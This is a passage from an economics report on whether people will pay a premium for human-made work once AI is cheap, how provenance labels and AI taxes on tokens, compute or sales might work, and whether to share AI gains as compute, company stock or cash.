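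These percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to a print's value, not the premium on human work. If the two kinds of print were worth the same when mass-produced, a unique human print would be worth 1.44/1.21, or 1.19, times as much as a unique AI print. In the interview, however, Imas said that the AI print's price did not depend on the number of copies, which would put the gap at 44% under the same assumption. He also said that people valued the unique human print much more than the AI one, but he gave no figure.

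He accepts that the labour share may fall, and argues only that it will not fall to zero. He also expects the argument to work better in rich countries than in poorer ones that depend on exporting standard goods.

### How sellers can show that a person made something

Buyers usually cannot recognise human work by looking at it, so they depend on labels. Three kinds are in use:

| Label | What it proves | How to fake it |
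|---|---|---|
| Certification mark | The maker promised that a person did the work | Make a false promise, or copy the logo |
| Signed provenance record | A particular device or program signed a statement about the file, and nobody has changed the file since | Photograph an AI image on a screen, or trick a camera into signing it |
| Recording of the work | The recording shows a plausible way of making the work | Copy an AI's output by hand, or generate the recording |

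The Authors Guild introduced a certification mark called "Human Authored" in 2025. An author signs an agreement stating that a person wrote the book, with an exception for minor uses of AI such as checking spelling. She can then print the logo on the cover, and readers can look the book up in a public register. The mark gives the Guild grounds to act against an author who lied, but someone has to discover the lie first.

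Signed provenance records rely on cryptography. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. For a photograph, it works like this:

1. The camera writes a statement of when and how it took the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the image, the short fingerprint described earlier, and signs the hash and the statement with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the camera's manufacturer.
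3. If the photographer edits the picture, her software adds a signed record of the changes that refers back to the original.
4. A buyer's software checks the signatures and recomputes the hash. If anyone has altered the image without recording it, the hashes differ.

The signature protects the statement from undetected changes, but the statement can still be false. A camera will put a valid signature on a photograph of an AI-generated picture shown on a good screen. In 2025, a user found that one Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode let him sign an image from another camera, and Nikon had to revoke its certificates. Many websites also strip these records from uploaded files, so a missing record is weak evidence of who made a picture. The method proves even less for a novel, since a word processor can record that text was typed but not who thought of it.

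Illustrators often film themselves drawing or publish a time-lapse to show that they made a picture. This was good evidence until 2024, when developers released Paints-Undo, a model that turns a finished picture into a believable time-lapse of someone drawing it. Live performance and work that a customer watches in person are much harder to fake.

#### What "human-made" should mean

Even an accurate label can mislead. In 2025, Christie's put up for auction a picture that a group of British painters had painted by hand from an image generated by an AI model called Keke. The label "hand-painted" would be accurate, but a buyer paying for human imagination would not be getting it. Labels should state which parts of the work a person did, because customers may care about only some of them.

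Sellers have good reason to blur the difference between human-made and AI-generated work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses 542,208 guesses by 11,123 people about whether pictures were human-made or AI-generated. People's favourites tended to be pictures they believed a person had made, but the two most popular were both AI-generated. A seller can therefore earn the same premium with a false label. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Cylon Problem and Informational Power* describes how the newspaper company McClatchy wanted reporters' names on machine-generated articles, partly so that Google would rank the articles higher. Journalists at several of its papers went on a byline strike.

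False labels also reduce what honest sellers can charge. Suppose a buyer would pay $10 extra for a drawing she knew was human-made, and the human work costs the seller $8 extra. If 30% of the labels are false and the buyer knows it, she will pay at most $7 extra. Honest sellers then lose $1 on each drawing and some leave, which raises the share of false labels. In this example, the market can last only while fewer than 20% of the labels are false.

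### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether buyers care about human involvement when labels are perfectly reliable. Their three preregistered studies had 1,025 participants and produced more than 1,600 computer games.

In Study 1, each of 296 people designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions for improving it. For the competing games, a language model wrote a single paragraph of instructions for the same coding agent. Unlike the people, it could not play the game or revise its idea. Each participant then tried a game as a buyer and named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer drew a random price, and the buyer paid it if it was below their maximum.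 Under this rule, people do best by naming what the game is worth to them. Designers received what their buyers were willing to pay.

Buyers offered an average of $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones. Study 2 recruited 180 professionals, including game developers, graphic designers and content creators, and the 549 buyers in Study 3 valued their games too. The professionals' games got higher quality ratings than the amateurs' but still sold for 0.16 standard deviations less than the AI's. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. Watching the AI design a game helped people improve their own games, but not enough to match the AI's.

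Across the studies, buyers who saw no labels offered 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones, and buyers who saw labels offered 6.0 cents more. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups (p = 0.79). The labels gave buyers new information, because those without labels could not tell the games apart. They gave AI-designed games a 59.3% chance of being human-designed and human-designed games a 58.2% chance. Buyers who saw labels remembered them correctly for 92.8% of games. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

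The designers had not expected this result. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs expected their own game to beat the AI's by 9 cents and professionals expected to win by 17 cents, but they changed their minds as soon as they read it. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people who wrongly expect to outcompete AI have little reason to retrain in time. Most of the designers had also enjoyed the work and were proud of it, and national income statistics would not record the loss of that enjoyment and pride.

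#### What the experiment leaves open

The result is strong evidence against relying on human taste to beat AI, at least for simple products, but weaker evidence about labels. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents on the labels' effect, so buyers could have been willing to pay up to about 7 cents more for human-made games, nearly a fifth of the price, which would have roughly cancelled the AI's lead.

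The labels also described the human games as the work of a participant "who worked with an AI", which was accurate because the coding agent wrote all the code. Buyers were therefore choosing between games made by AI with a human director and games made by AI without one. Their choices could not show whether any of them would pay more for a game made without AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann list other limits of their experiment. The games were cheap, designers spent minutes rather than weeks on them, and buyers played for about a minute. Buyers did not know the designers, and familiarity might create a preference that a label cannot. Conlon and Schwardmann expect the findings to apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books. The experiment did not test work in which customers meet the worker in person, such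 as nursing or teaching.

### What people say and what they pay

Survey results are much more hopeful, though nobody in the two studies described here had to buy anything. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Columbia Business School describes an exercise in which people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less than human-made art. At that rate, the human label would make a picture worth 2.6 times as much (1/0.38).

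Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured the same people's opinions and payments. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the readers that AI had written it and led the rest to believe that Brown had. Readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

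Readers who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, and in particular found it less authentic. But they offered only 0.2 cents (1.1%) less for the ending, and nearly as much typing time. Afterwards, 36.6% of all participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them, those who had seen the AI label offered about as much as those who had not. Labels may matter more when readers are choosing which story to start, or when others can see what they bought, but the experiment tested neither situation.

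Physical objects may be different. The prints that Imas and Mandel sold for real money did gain more from a human maker, whereas the stories and games were digital files that anyone could copy. This fits Imas's theory that people pay for something exclusive. However, an earlier laboratory experiment by Lane, Pickard and Walker, *No silver lining*, reported that buyers were indifferent between human and AI production. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) sets out a design for larger auctions in which about 1,000 people bid on either art prints or mugs with haiku on them, and each person sees only human-made or only AI-generated items. The researchers first remove any item whose origin people can guess, so that only the label can explain a difference in bids. They predict lower bids for AI-generated items, both prints and mugs.

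How people compare the items also matters. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) found a preference for human art when people chose between two pictures, though ratings of single pictures had not reliably shown one. A shop might therefore sell more human work if it puts labelled human and AI work side by side than if it sells them separately. But the game buyers also saw both kinds and still preferred the AI's.

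For care and advice, researchers have mostly measured ratings and choices instead of payments. In 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine studies with 6,282 people who received AI-written replies about emotional experiences. People found the same replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them, and they preferred a human when they wanted someone to share their feelings. Imas's argument is more plausible for care and advice than for computer games, because a reply from someone who cares is different from a well-worded text. Researchers don't know how much people would pay for that difference.

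Sales data are less encouraging. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online image marketplace before and after it admitted labelled AI-generated images. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that sales rose but the AI images displaced human creators. The labels did not protect these creators, perhaps because many customers needed a picture for a website and did not mind where it came from. Fortune (2026) reports that AI-made apps, by contrast, are less popular. The researcher it interviewed suggests that some customers look for human-added value, but also that inexperienced people who build apps with AI make worse ones. Only the first reason would still apply if AI improved.

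### How large the premium has to be

Suppose a product takes human work that costs *H*, or AI that costs *C*, and both versions have other costs *S*, such as materials, rent and delivery. The human version can cover its costs only if buyers will pay a premium of at least

(H − C) / (S + C)

over the AI version's price. The table applies this to some invented but plausible products, with human work at $30 an hour or $62,000 a year:

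| Product | Human work (*H*) | AI or machine (*C*) | Other costs (*S*) | Premium needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in a café | $1.00 | $0.20 | $4.00 | 19% |
| Novel that took a year and sells 20,000 copies | $3.10 | about $0 | $12.00 | 26% |
| Framed portrait | $60.00 | $0.10 | $40.00 | 149% |
| Novel that took a year and sells 2,000 copies | $31.00 | about $0 | $12.00 | 258% |
| An hour of online counselling | $30.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 | 483% |
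| The same portrait as a digital file | $60.00 | $0.10 | $1.00 | 5,445% |

If the 19% gap implied by the art prints held for other products, it would just cover the extra cost of a barista. The 163% premium implied by the Columbia exercise would also cover the extra cost of a human-made framed portrait, if people really paid what they say they would. Neither would come close to covering the extra cost of a human counsellor or digital illustrator. Counsellors and illustrators would need buyers who hardly see an AI version as a substitute, and some people may feel that way about counselling.

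The formula assumes that both versions are equally good. If customers prefer the AI version when they see no labels, as they did with the games, the human version has to make up that difference too.

Cheaper AI makes the percentages worse, especially if it also lowers the other costs. The dollar amounts behave differently. However cheap AI becomes, the human hour of counselling never needs to cost more than $30 extra at today's wage. A household whose income has doubled can afford that more easily, which is the strongest point in Imas's favour. The wage ceiling from the start of the report becomes

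w ≤ a × p + b

where *b* is what buyers will pay extra for an hour of human work. As the cost of compute falls towards zero, *b* alone determines how much a worker can earn.

### How many people this could employ

Imas estimates that the sectors he has in mind, such as education, care and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. We can't tell from current employment how many would keep their jobs. Schools and hospitals have needed people because no machine could do the work, and parents and patients may or may not pay to keep a human once a machine can. Imas himself says that economists lack the data. He wants researchers to offer customers versions of a service in which AI does different tasks, and measure how much more they will pay to keep a person in each one.

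There could be enough money to pay many people for human-made work. Paying 50 million people $62,000 each would cost $3.1 trillion a year, about a tenth of what the US economy now produces. If the economy grew tenfold and pay stayed the same, the cost would be about 1% of output.

The economist Phil Trammell doubts that spending on people will keep pace as incomes grow. His Forethought essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* accepts that some goods are "human-intrinsic", such as a concert by human musicians. But in the interview with Patel, he compared today's forecasters to a Mongolian in the distant past who knows only horses, yurts, yogurt and singers. He might expect his rich descendants to have all the yogurt they want and spend the rest on singers. Those descendants instead invented new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed negligible. In a reply to Imas's essay,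 Trammell adds that what rich people buy today is also a poor guide to future spending, because they choose from today's products.

Imas and Trammell partly answer different questions. Spending on human work can shrink as a share of a fast-growing economy and still pay for many jobs. Those workers would avoid poverty, but they would have less and less influence over what the economy produces, which is the relative disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe.

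The number of jobs also depends on who has money to spend. A reader of Imas's essay objected that it assumes the gains from AI will reach most of the population. This assumption matters because personal services take up the customer's time as well as the worker's. If 50 million Americans each provided 35 hours a week of one-to-one services, the country's 340 million people would each have to receive about 5 hours a week. If only the richest tenth could afford them, each would need about 51 hours a week of tutoring, therapy and coaching. The limit is not strict, since tailors and cooks can work while their customers do something else, but a small group of owners is unlikely to want enough human company to employ everyone else.

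## Metering AI use so that it can be taxed

Governments may have to support people who cannot sell their work, but they now get most of their revenue by taxing work. In the United States, labour taxes such as income and payroll taxes bring in about three-quarters of federal revenue, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). To tax AI instead, a government needs something to count and a way to stop firms from hiding it.

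### How far revenue could fall

US federal revenue would drop by 15% if wages fell by a fifth, labour taxes fell in proportion and other taxes stayed the same. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that the Windfall Trust's worst case for developed countries is also a 15% fall. In 2024, the Congressional Budget Office thought revenue could fall if displaced workers stayed out of work or took worse jobs, but that new jobs might make up for the loss.

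A government could raise tax rates on the remaining wages, but people work less as the rate goes up. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give the formula:

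maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital gets 40% of income, roughly its share today, the maximum is 46% of GDP. If capital gets 90%, the maximum is under 10%, well below the about 17% of GDP that the US federal government now collects from all its taxes.

### What a government could count

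Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes on AI. Most of them use one of these bases:

| Tax base | Who has the records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | AI provider or cloud company | A token can be worth a lot or almost nothing |
| Sales of AI services | AI provider | Firms can hide AI sales inside other products |
| Compute | Cloud company, or a meter in the chip | Better algorithms need less of it for the same work |
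| Electricity | Power company | The meter cannot tell AI from video streaming |
| Automated jobs | Employer | Nobody records a job that a firm never created |
| Profits and capital income | Companies and investors | Firms can report low profits or move them abroad |

Ordinary profit taxes don't require metering AI use, but they currently miss much of the industry. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

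### Counting tokens

AI providers already count tokens to bill their customers. Irwin and colleagues would add a second count by the cloud company whose processors run the model:

1. The provider reports how many tokens its customers used.
2. The cloud company checks this number against its own logs.
3. If it cannot verify the number, it charges for the average use of that type of model, with separate averages for different languages. Norway taxes oil in a similar way.
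4. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model generated its answers.
5. The cloud company reports the tax due to the government.

Providers could often split the same text into fewer tokens, secretly substitute a different model, or misreport the reasoning tokens that many models generate but customers never see. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved steps 2 and 3, so audits would currently need the full inspection in step 4. The second count is also not independent if the same company develops the model and owns the data centre, as Google does.

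Much of this metering work may be unnecessary. Irwin and colleagues define their tax as a percentage of the customer's bill, so a tax office could check it from invoices, as it does with other sales taxes. The office would need a reliable token count only if the tax were a fixed amount per token.

### Counting computation

A compute tax would charge for arithmetic operations. A language model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. A model that uses 3 billion parameters performs about 6 billion operations per token, and one that uses 300 billion performs about 600 billion. The tax per token would be 100 times as high for the larger model, which reflects its running costs much better than a token count does.

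Irwin and colleagues object that if better software halves the operations needed to write the code for a website, the compute tax also halves, even though the AI replaces just as much human work. They say a token tax would stay the same. A fixed charge per token would, but their percentage tax would fall as soon as the provider passed its savings on to customers.

Cloud companies already record how much computing power each customer uses. No outside company keeps such records for a firm that runs its own processors, so the meter would have to be in the chip. It would count operations, sign the total with a secret key and send it to the tax office, which would compare it with a register of chips and their owners.

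Some parts of a tax meter already exist. Graphics processors have usage counters. Remote attestation, described earlier, can show which software a machine is running, and Intel has sold server processors that can certify how much a customer uses some optional features. But a tax meter would also have to withstand tampering by its owner, and millions of chips already in use don't have one. Irwin and colleagues treat on-chip tracking and a worldwide chip register as topics for research, so a government could not rely on either now.

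A government could also tax chips when firms buy them, another option on Ramzanali's list. This would reach firms that run their own models, but the tax on a chip would be the same however much the firm used it. A 10% tax on a $30,000 processor that lasts five years comes to $600 a year, however many workers the processor replaces.

### What happens when AI gets cheaper

A fixed charge and a percentage can start out equal and soon have very different effects. Suppose AI costs $10 per million tokens, and the government charges either $1 per million tokens or 10% of the price. The price then falls tenfold, and use rises fivefold:

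| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens sold | 100 trillion | 500 trillion |
| Sales | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Revenue from the $1 levy | $100 million | $500 million |
| Revenue from the 10% sales tax | $100 million | $50 million |

If the price of AI use falls to a tenth and use rises fivefold, a fixed levy per unit of use raises five times as much revenue, but it grows from 10% of the price to 100%. A sales tax raises half as much as before, because its revenue grows only if use rises by a larger factor than the price falls.

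The table overstates how much the fixed levy would raise, because a 100% tax would discourage use. With the levy included, customers' costs fall only from $11 to $2. If customers respond to price as the table assumes, use rises 3.3-fold and the levy raises about $330 million. The government could keep adjusting the levy to 10% of the average price, but it would then be, in effect, a sales tax.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the token price of reaching a given score on a test was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Prices for the best models have fallen much more slowly, because each new model does more. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output from GPT-4 in March 2023 and $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025. These figures are old for such a fast-moving market, but they show that how fast prices appear to fall depends on whether a tax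 office tracks the price of a fixed level of performance or the price of the best models.

The price per task is harder to agree on, because newer models often use many more tokens. Suppose a model once answered a legal question in 500 tokens at $60 per million, for 3 cents. A newer model uses 20,000 tokens on the same question at $10 per million, for 20 cents. The price per answer has risen almost sevenfold, even though each token costs a sixth as much. But if a small model can now match the old answer for 0.02 cents, someone could equally say the price of the task has fallen 150-fold.

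The tax under the $1 levy would rise from 0.05 cents on the old answer to 2 cents on the newer model's answer, while the 10% sales tax would rise from 0.3 cents to 2 cents. A fixed levy therefore rises steeply when models reason for longer, even if the answer is worth no more to the customer.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) likewise finds that revenue is a better tax base than token counts, because revenue more closely tracks the value of what AI produces. The paper's ranking of taxes depends partly on an assumption about how the economy divides between AI and robots.

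### Ways around the meter

A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 2% to the price of a model that costs $50 per million tokens and 1,000% to the price of one that costs 10 cents. People who can afford only the cheapest models would pay the highest rate, and so would speakers of languages that the software splits into more tokens than English. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids both problems.

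**Self-hosting.** A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers buys no tokens. If a provider charges $1 per million tokens and the levy adds another $1, a firm that can run the model itself for $1.50 will switch. The government then collects nothing, and the firm spends 50 cents more than the provider charges before tax. A 3% tax would raise the provider's price only to $1.03, so the firm would have no reason to switch. Low rates are therefore much easier to enforce than high ones.

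**Foreign data centres.** A tax on sales can be charged where the customer is, as value-added tax (VAT) already is when Europeans pay for foreign streaming services. Irwin and colleagues consider this a major advantage because countries without AI companies would also get revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey's objection that taxing domestic AI makes untaxed foreign models more attractive and that enforcement would require surveillance. Businesses could avoid the tax most easily. For example, an insurer could have a foreign subsidiary process its claims with AI, then buy claims processing from it instead of tokens. Small countries also risk retaliation, since the United States has threatened tariffs over taxes on its digital companies.

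A company that sells AI as part of a package can reduce a tax on AI revenue by declaring that little of the price is for AI. Suppose an office package costs $30 a month, and its maker declares that $1 of this is for AI. A 3% tax on AI revenue yields 3 cents. If the same AI would cost $5 when sold separately, a 2% tax on the value of its tokens yields 10 cents. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a bill in the US House of Representatives would charge whichever is higher. One of its sponsors, Greg Casar, says the combination also stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. The tax office would still have to decide what tokens are worth when they aren't sold separately.

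Metering cannot reveal why someone is using AI, so the deaf couriers whose chatbot helped them complete more deliveries would pay the same rate as an insurer replacing its claims handlers. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* makes a similar point and adds that the boundary between AI uses that complement workers and those that replace them will keep shifting.

A tax on layoffs would be better aimed, but it would be easy to avoid. An employer can wait for people to leave and not replace them, and a new company that uses AI from the start has nobody to lay off. The tax might even discourage firms from hiring people they may later need to dismiss.

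### Should governments tax automation?

Economists usually advise against taxing what firms use in production, because it can push them towards more expensive methods. If a machine can do a job for $9 and a person charges $10, a 20% tax on the machine raises its cost to $10.80, and the firm hires the person. The person has a job, but production costs $1 more and the tax raises no money.

Taxing people more than machines can lead employers to replace workers who would be cheaper without the tax. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour, and her employer pays a 7.65% US payroll tax on top, for a total of $32.30. The employer would replace her with an AI that costs $31 an hour, although without the tax she would be cheaper. Taxing the AI at the same rate would raise its cost to $33.37, and she would keep her job.

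In 2020, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the US tax system took more than 25% of labour income but only about 5% of the income from software and equipment. Cutting taxes on work would also narrow this gap, but it would worsen the revenue shortage.

Models of the best tax on industrial robots mostly support a small or temporary one. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated the best rate at 1% to 3.7%. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a government should tax robots while workers who cannot change occupation are still working, and stop once those workers retire. Both models are about machines that replace some workers and leave good jobs for others, so they provide little evidence about an economy in which AI can do nearly everything.

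The wage ceiling from the start of the report shows how little a moderate tax could do for jobs that AI does much more cheaply. With a tax rate *t* on AI, and ignoring taxes on wages, it becomes

w ≤ a × p × (1 + t)

In the insurance example, using AI to replace an hour of a handler's work costs $12. A 35% tax raises that to $16.20, and it would take a 150% tax to match the $30 an hour that handlers earn. If a better algorithm then halves the processor time, handlers would have to work for $8.10 an hour or less to compete, even with the 35% tax. The case for taxing AI at such rates therefore depends mostly on the revenue it raises.

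#### Taxing the customer or the capital

For raising revenue, Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes at different times. While people still buy most of what the economy produces, they would rely on consumption taxes. A constant tax on spending works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. It reaches people who live on investments without discouraging saving.

In this period, Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when the buyer is a final consumer. Someone who pays for a chatbot at home would pay the tax, but an insurer that uses AI to settle claims would not. Its customers would instead pay consumption tax on their insurance. Governments could collect both taxes through existing VAT or sales tax systems. The insurer would have no extra reason to keep its staff, as Korinek and Lockwood deliberately leave out the use of taxes to steer technology. If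 businesses buy most AI, exempting them also removes most of the token tax's base, and the general consumption tax would have to raise nearly all the revenue.

Later, AI systems might own or control much of the economy and use its output to build more AI, so that little of it reaches human consumers. Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI capital directly at that stage. They compare setting the tax rate to deciding how much of a growing stock to harvest, since taking more now leaves less to grow for later. In their simplest model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. On $100 trillion of AI capital, that would raise $4 trillion in the first year. By then, however, the state would depend on AI for revenue much as rentier states depend on oil. Irwin and colleagues want token taxes written into law before governments lose their reason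 to care about citizens.

In both periods, a government can tax economic rents, the part of a return above the minimum investors would have accepted. If a company would have built a data centre for an 8% return and earns 30%, the government could take much of the other 22 points and the company would still have built it. Rents are hard to recognise, though, because a 30% return may be compensation for the risk of losing everything. If investors expect the government to tax that compensation away, they may not fund the next risky project.

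### The proposals and the sums involved

The bill that Casar introduced with Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would set a tax of 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue while unemployment is at or below 5%. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for new jobs. Casar told the *New York Times* that AI use would grow along with the unemployment it caused, whereas corporate profits might not. But the rates would depend on unemployment from any cause, so an ordinary recession would also raise the tax on AI.

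Some people in the industry support similar taxes. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10% surcharge on token bills, which The AI Daily Brief compares to what employers pay in payroll taxes. He argues in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* for saving the money first and deciding later how to help displaced workers. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposed a public wealth fund.

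The hedge fund Bridgewater has gone much further. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*, which follows a *New York Post* report, says the firm proposes a 35% token tax to buy shares in AI companies for citizens, and that the tax could raise up to $600 billion by 2030. HedgeCo Insights' *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether governments can meter AI use for tax. Bridgewater's web page *Artificial Intelligence* lists what is probably the underlying paper, from August 2026, with a summary that calls for immediate action but does not mention the tax.

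The press reports do not make clear whether the $600 billion is for one year or several. For the tax to raise that much in one year, taxable AI sales would have to reach $1.7 trillion. On the same sales, Amodei's 3% would raise about $51 billion and Weinberg's 10% about $171 billion. US labour taxes bring in roughly $3.9 trillion a year, so even Bridgewater's rate would replace about 15% of that revenue if the $600 billion is for one year, and about 4% if it covers four.

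Bunn and Muresiano (2026) of the Tax Foundation argue in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* that the tax code doesn't need an "apocalypse clause". Still, a government could try a small percentage tax on AI sales using little more than invoices. The tax office would then have a record of how fast AI sales are growing and how many firms run their own models instead of buying AI. Replacing a large part of wage taxes would take much broader taxes on consumption, profits or capital.

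## Sharing AI gains as computing power, company stock or cash

A government that manages to tax AI must decide what to give people. Most proposals would pay cash, and some would give everyone a stake in AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also suggested handing out computing power.

| | Computing power | Company stock | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Data centres reserve capacity, or a government buys it | Companies issue or donate shares | Taxes, or the returns on a fund |
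| How it reaches people | An account of hours to use, pool or sell | A fund pays out, or people hold the shares themselves | Bank transfer, cheque or digital wallet |
| What changes its value | The price of compute | Share prices | Inflation |
| Who can take it away | Whoever runs the data centre or sets the allotment | The fund's managers or the legislature | Whoever sets the payment |

### Universal basic compute

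On a podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether the future might need "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would get a slice of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model, and could use it, sell it or donate it to something like cancer research. The general term for such a payment is a compute dividend. Altman described an idea, not a design, but a working system could look like this:

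1. A law requires data centres to reserve part of their capacity, or a government rents it.
2. Each person who has proved that she is a real and unique person gets an account, and the system adds processor-hours to it every day.
3. She spends the hours on running an AI, lends them to a shared project or offers them on an exchange.
4. The data centre runs the job of whoever ends up with the hours.

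At the earlier price of $3 per processor-hour, one hour a day is worth $1,095 a year. Giving 340 million Americans an hour a day each would take about 14 million processors running day and night. If the government took a tenth of the country's capacity to supply those hours, the country would need about 142 million processors, which is probably more than the world has today.

Unused hours of compute also cannot be saved for later. If people used only a tenth of their hours and could not sell the rest, about $335 billion worth would be wasted each year. A compute dividend therefore needs a resale market, and an exchange that sells unused hours automatically.

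A single hour is little use to the biggest buyers. A company that wants 10,000 linked processors around the clock would need the allotments of 240,000 people, so software would have to bundle them. If only a few companies could use such large bundles, they might not bid much against each other. If the price were $2 an hour instead of $3, each seller would earn $365 less a year. The exchange could set a minimum price, but some hours would go unsold.

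If nearly everyone sells their compute, the scheme is a complicated way to pay cash, and the compute goes to the same companies as before. The scheme would do more for people with something of their own to run, such as the boiler engineer with her personal model or tenants whose AI representatives are negotiating with a landlord. Most people also need cash for rent, which they can't pay with computing time.

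#### When compute gets cheaper

The value of a right to computing power depends heavily on the unit used to define it. Suppose the price of a processor-hour halves while the country's capacity triples. A right to one hour a day falls in value from $1,095 to $548 a year. A right to a fixed share of capacity that starts at one hour a day grows to three hours, worth $1,643 a year. A right to a fixed number of tokens would probably lose the most value, since better algorithms and cheaper hardware both lower the price of a given level of AI performance.

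Even a good compute dividend protects people against pay losses from better algorithms but not from cheaper hardware. Either can halve the insurance claims handler's wage ceiling. If better algorithms halve it, an hour of compute can still sell for $3, or more if the new algorithms attract buyers. If cheaper hardware halves it, her fixed allotment of compute also loses half its value, so her wage and her dividend would fall together. She would still benefit from anything that cheaper compute makes less expensive.

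No trial seems to have given ordinary people compute they could sell. The closest programmes give away access to a product. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of its ChatGPT Go subscription. Subscribers cannot sell the queries they don't use, and the company decides which model they get and when the offer ends. A share of the computing time on one company's model would also be under that company's control. Rights to processors that can run any open-weight model would be harder to withdraw, though the data centre's operator could still cut people off.

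### Half of every large AI company

Shares would give people a claim on profits as well as on machines. In June 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, introduced a bill to put half of each large AI company in a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or the state. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the bill would cover any company with yearly sales of $200 million or more from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations.

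The bill's text, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, requires companies to pay in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of the company. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100. No money enters the company, so each old share loses about half its value. A saver with $20,000 in AI companies would lose about $10,000, almost ten years of the payments she could expect in return.

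The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and promises that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct:

| Value of the fund | Paid out each year at 5% | For each of 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 trillion (valuations halve) | $175 billion | $515 |
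| $7 trillion (the estimate) | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| $420 trillion | $21 trillion | $62,000 |

For the fund to pay everyone the median full-time US wage (last row), its value would have to rise sixtyfold, and its yearly payout would be about two thirds of current US GDP.

A crash might not cut the payments all at once. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a legislative tracker's page on the bill, describes the payout as 5% of the fund's average market value. If the average covered three years and valuations suddenly halved, the payment would fall from $1,030 to $858, then $686, then $515. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would still end up with half as much.

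#### Finding the $350 billion

Fortune (2026) describes the payments as coming from a 5% dividend that the AI companies are expected to pay. According to the bill's summary, the fund would instead pay out 5% of its own market value, regardless of the companies' dividends. The difference matters because many AI companies pay small dividends or none. Companies pay the same dividend on every share, so to send the fund $350 billion they would also have to pay their other shareholders $350 billion.

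The fund could sell shares to make up the difference. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. But American Action Forum reads the bill as fixing the government's stake permanently at 50%, in which case the fund could not keep selling.

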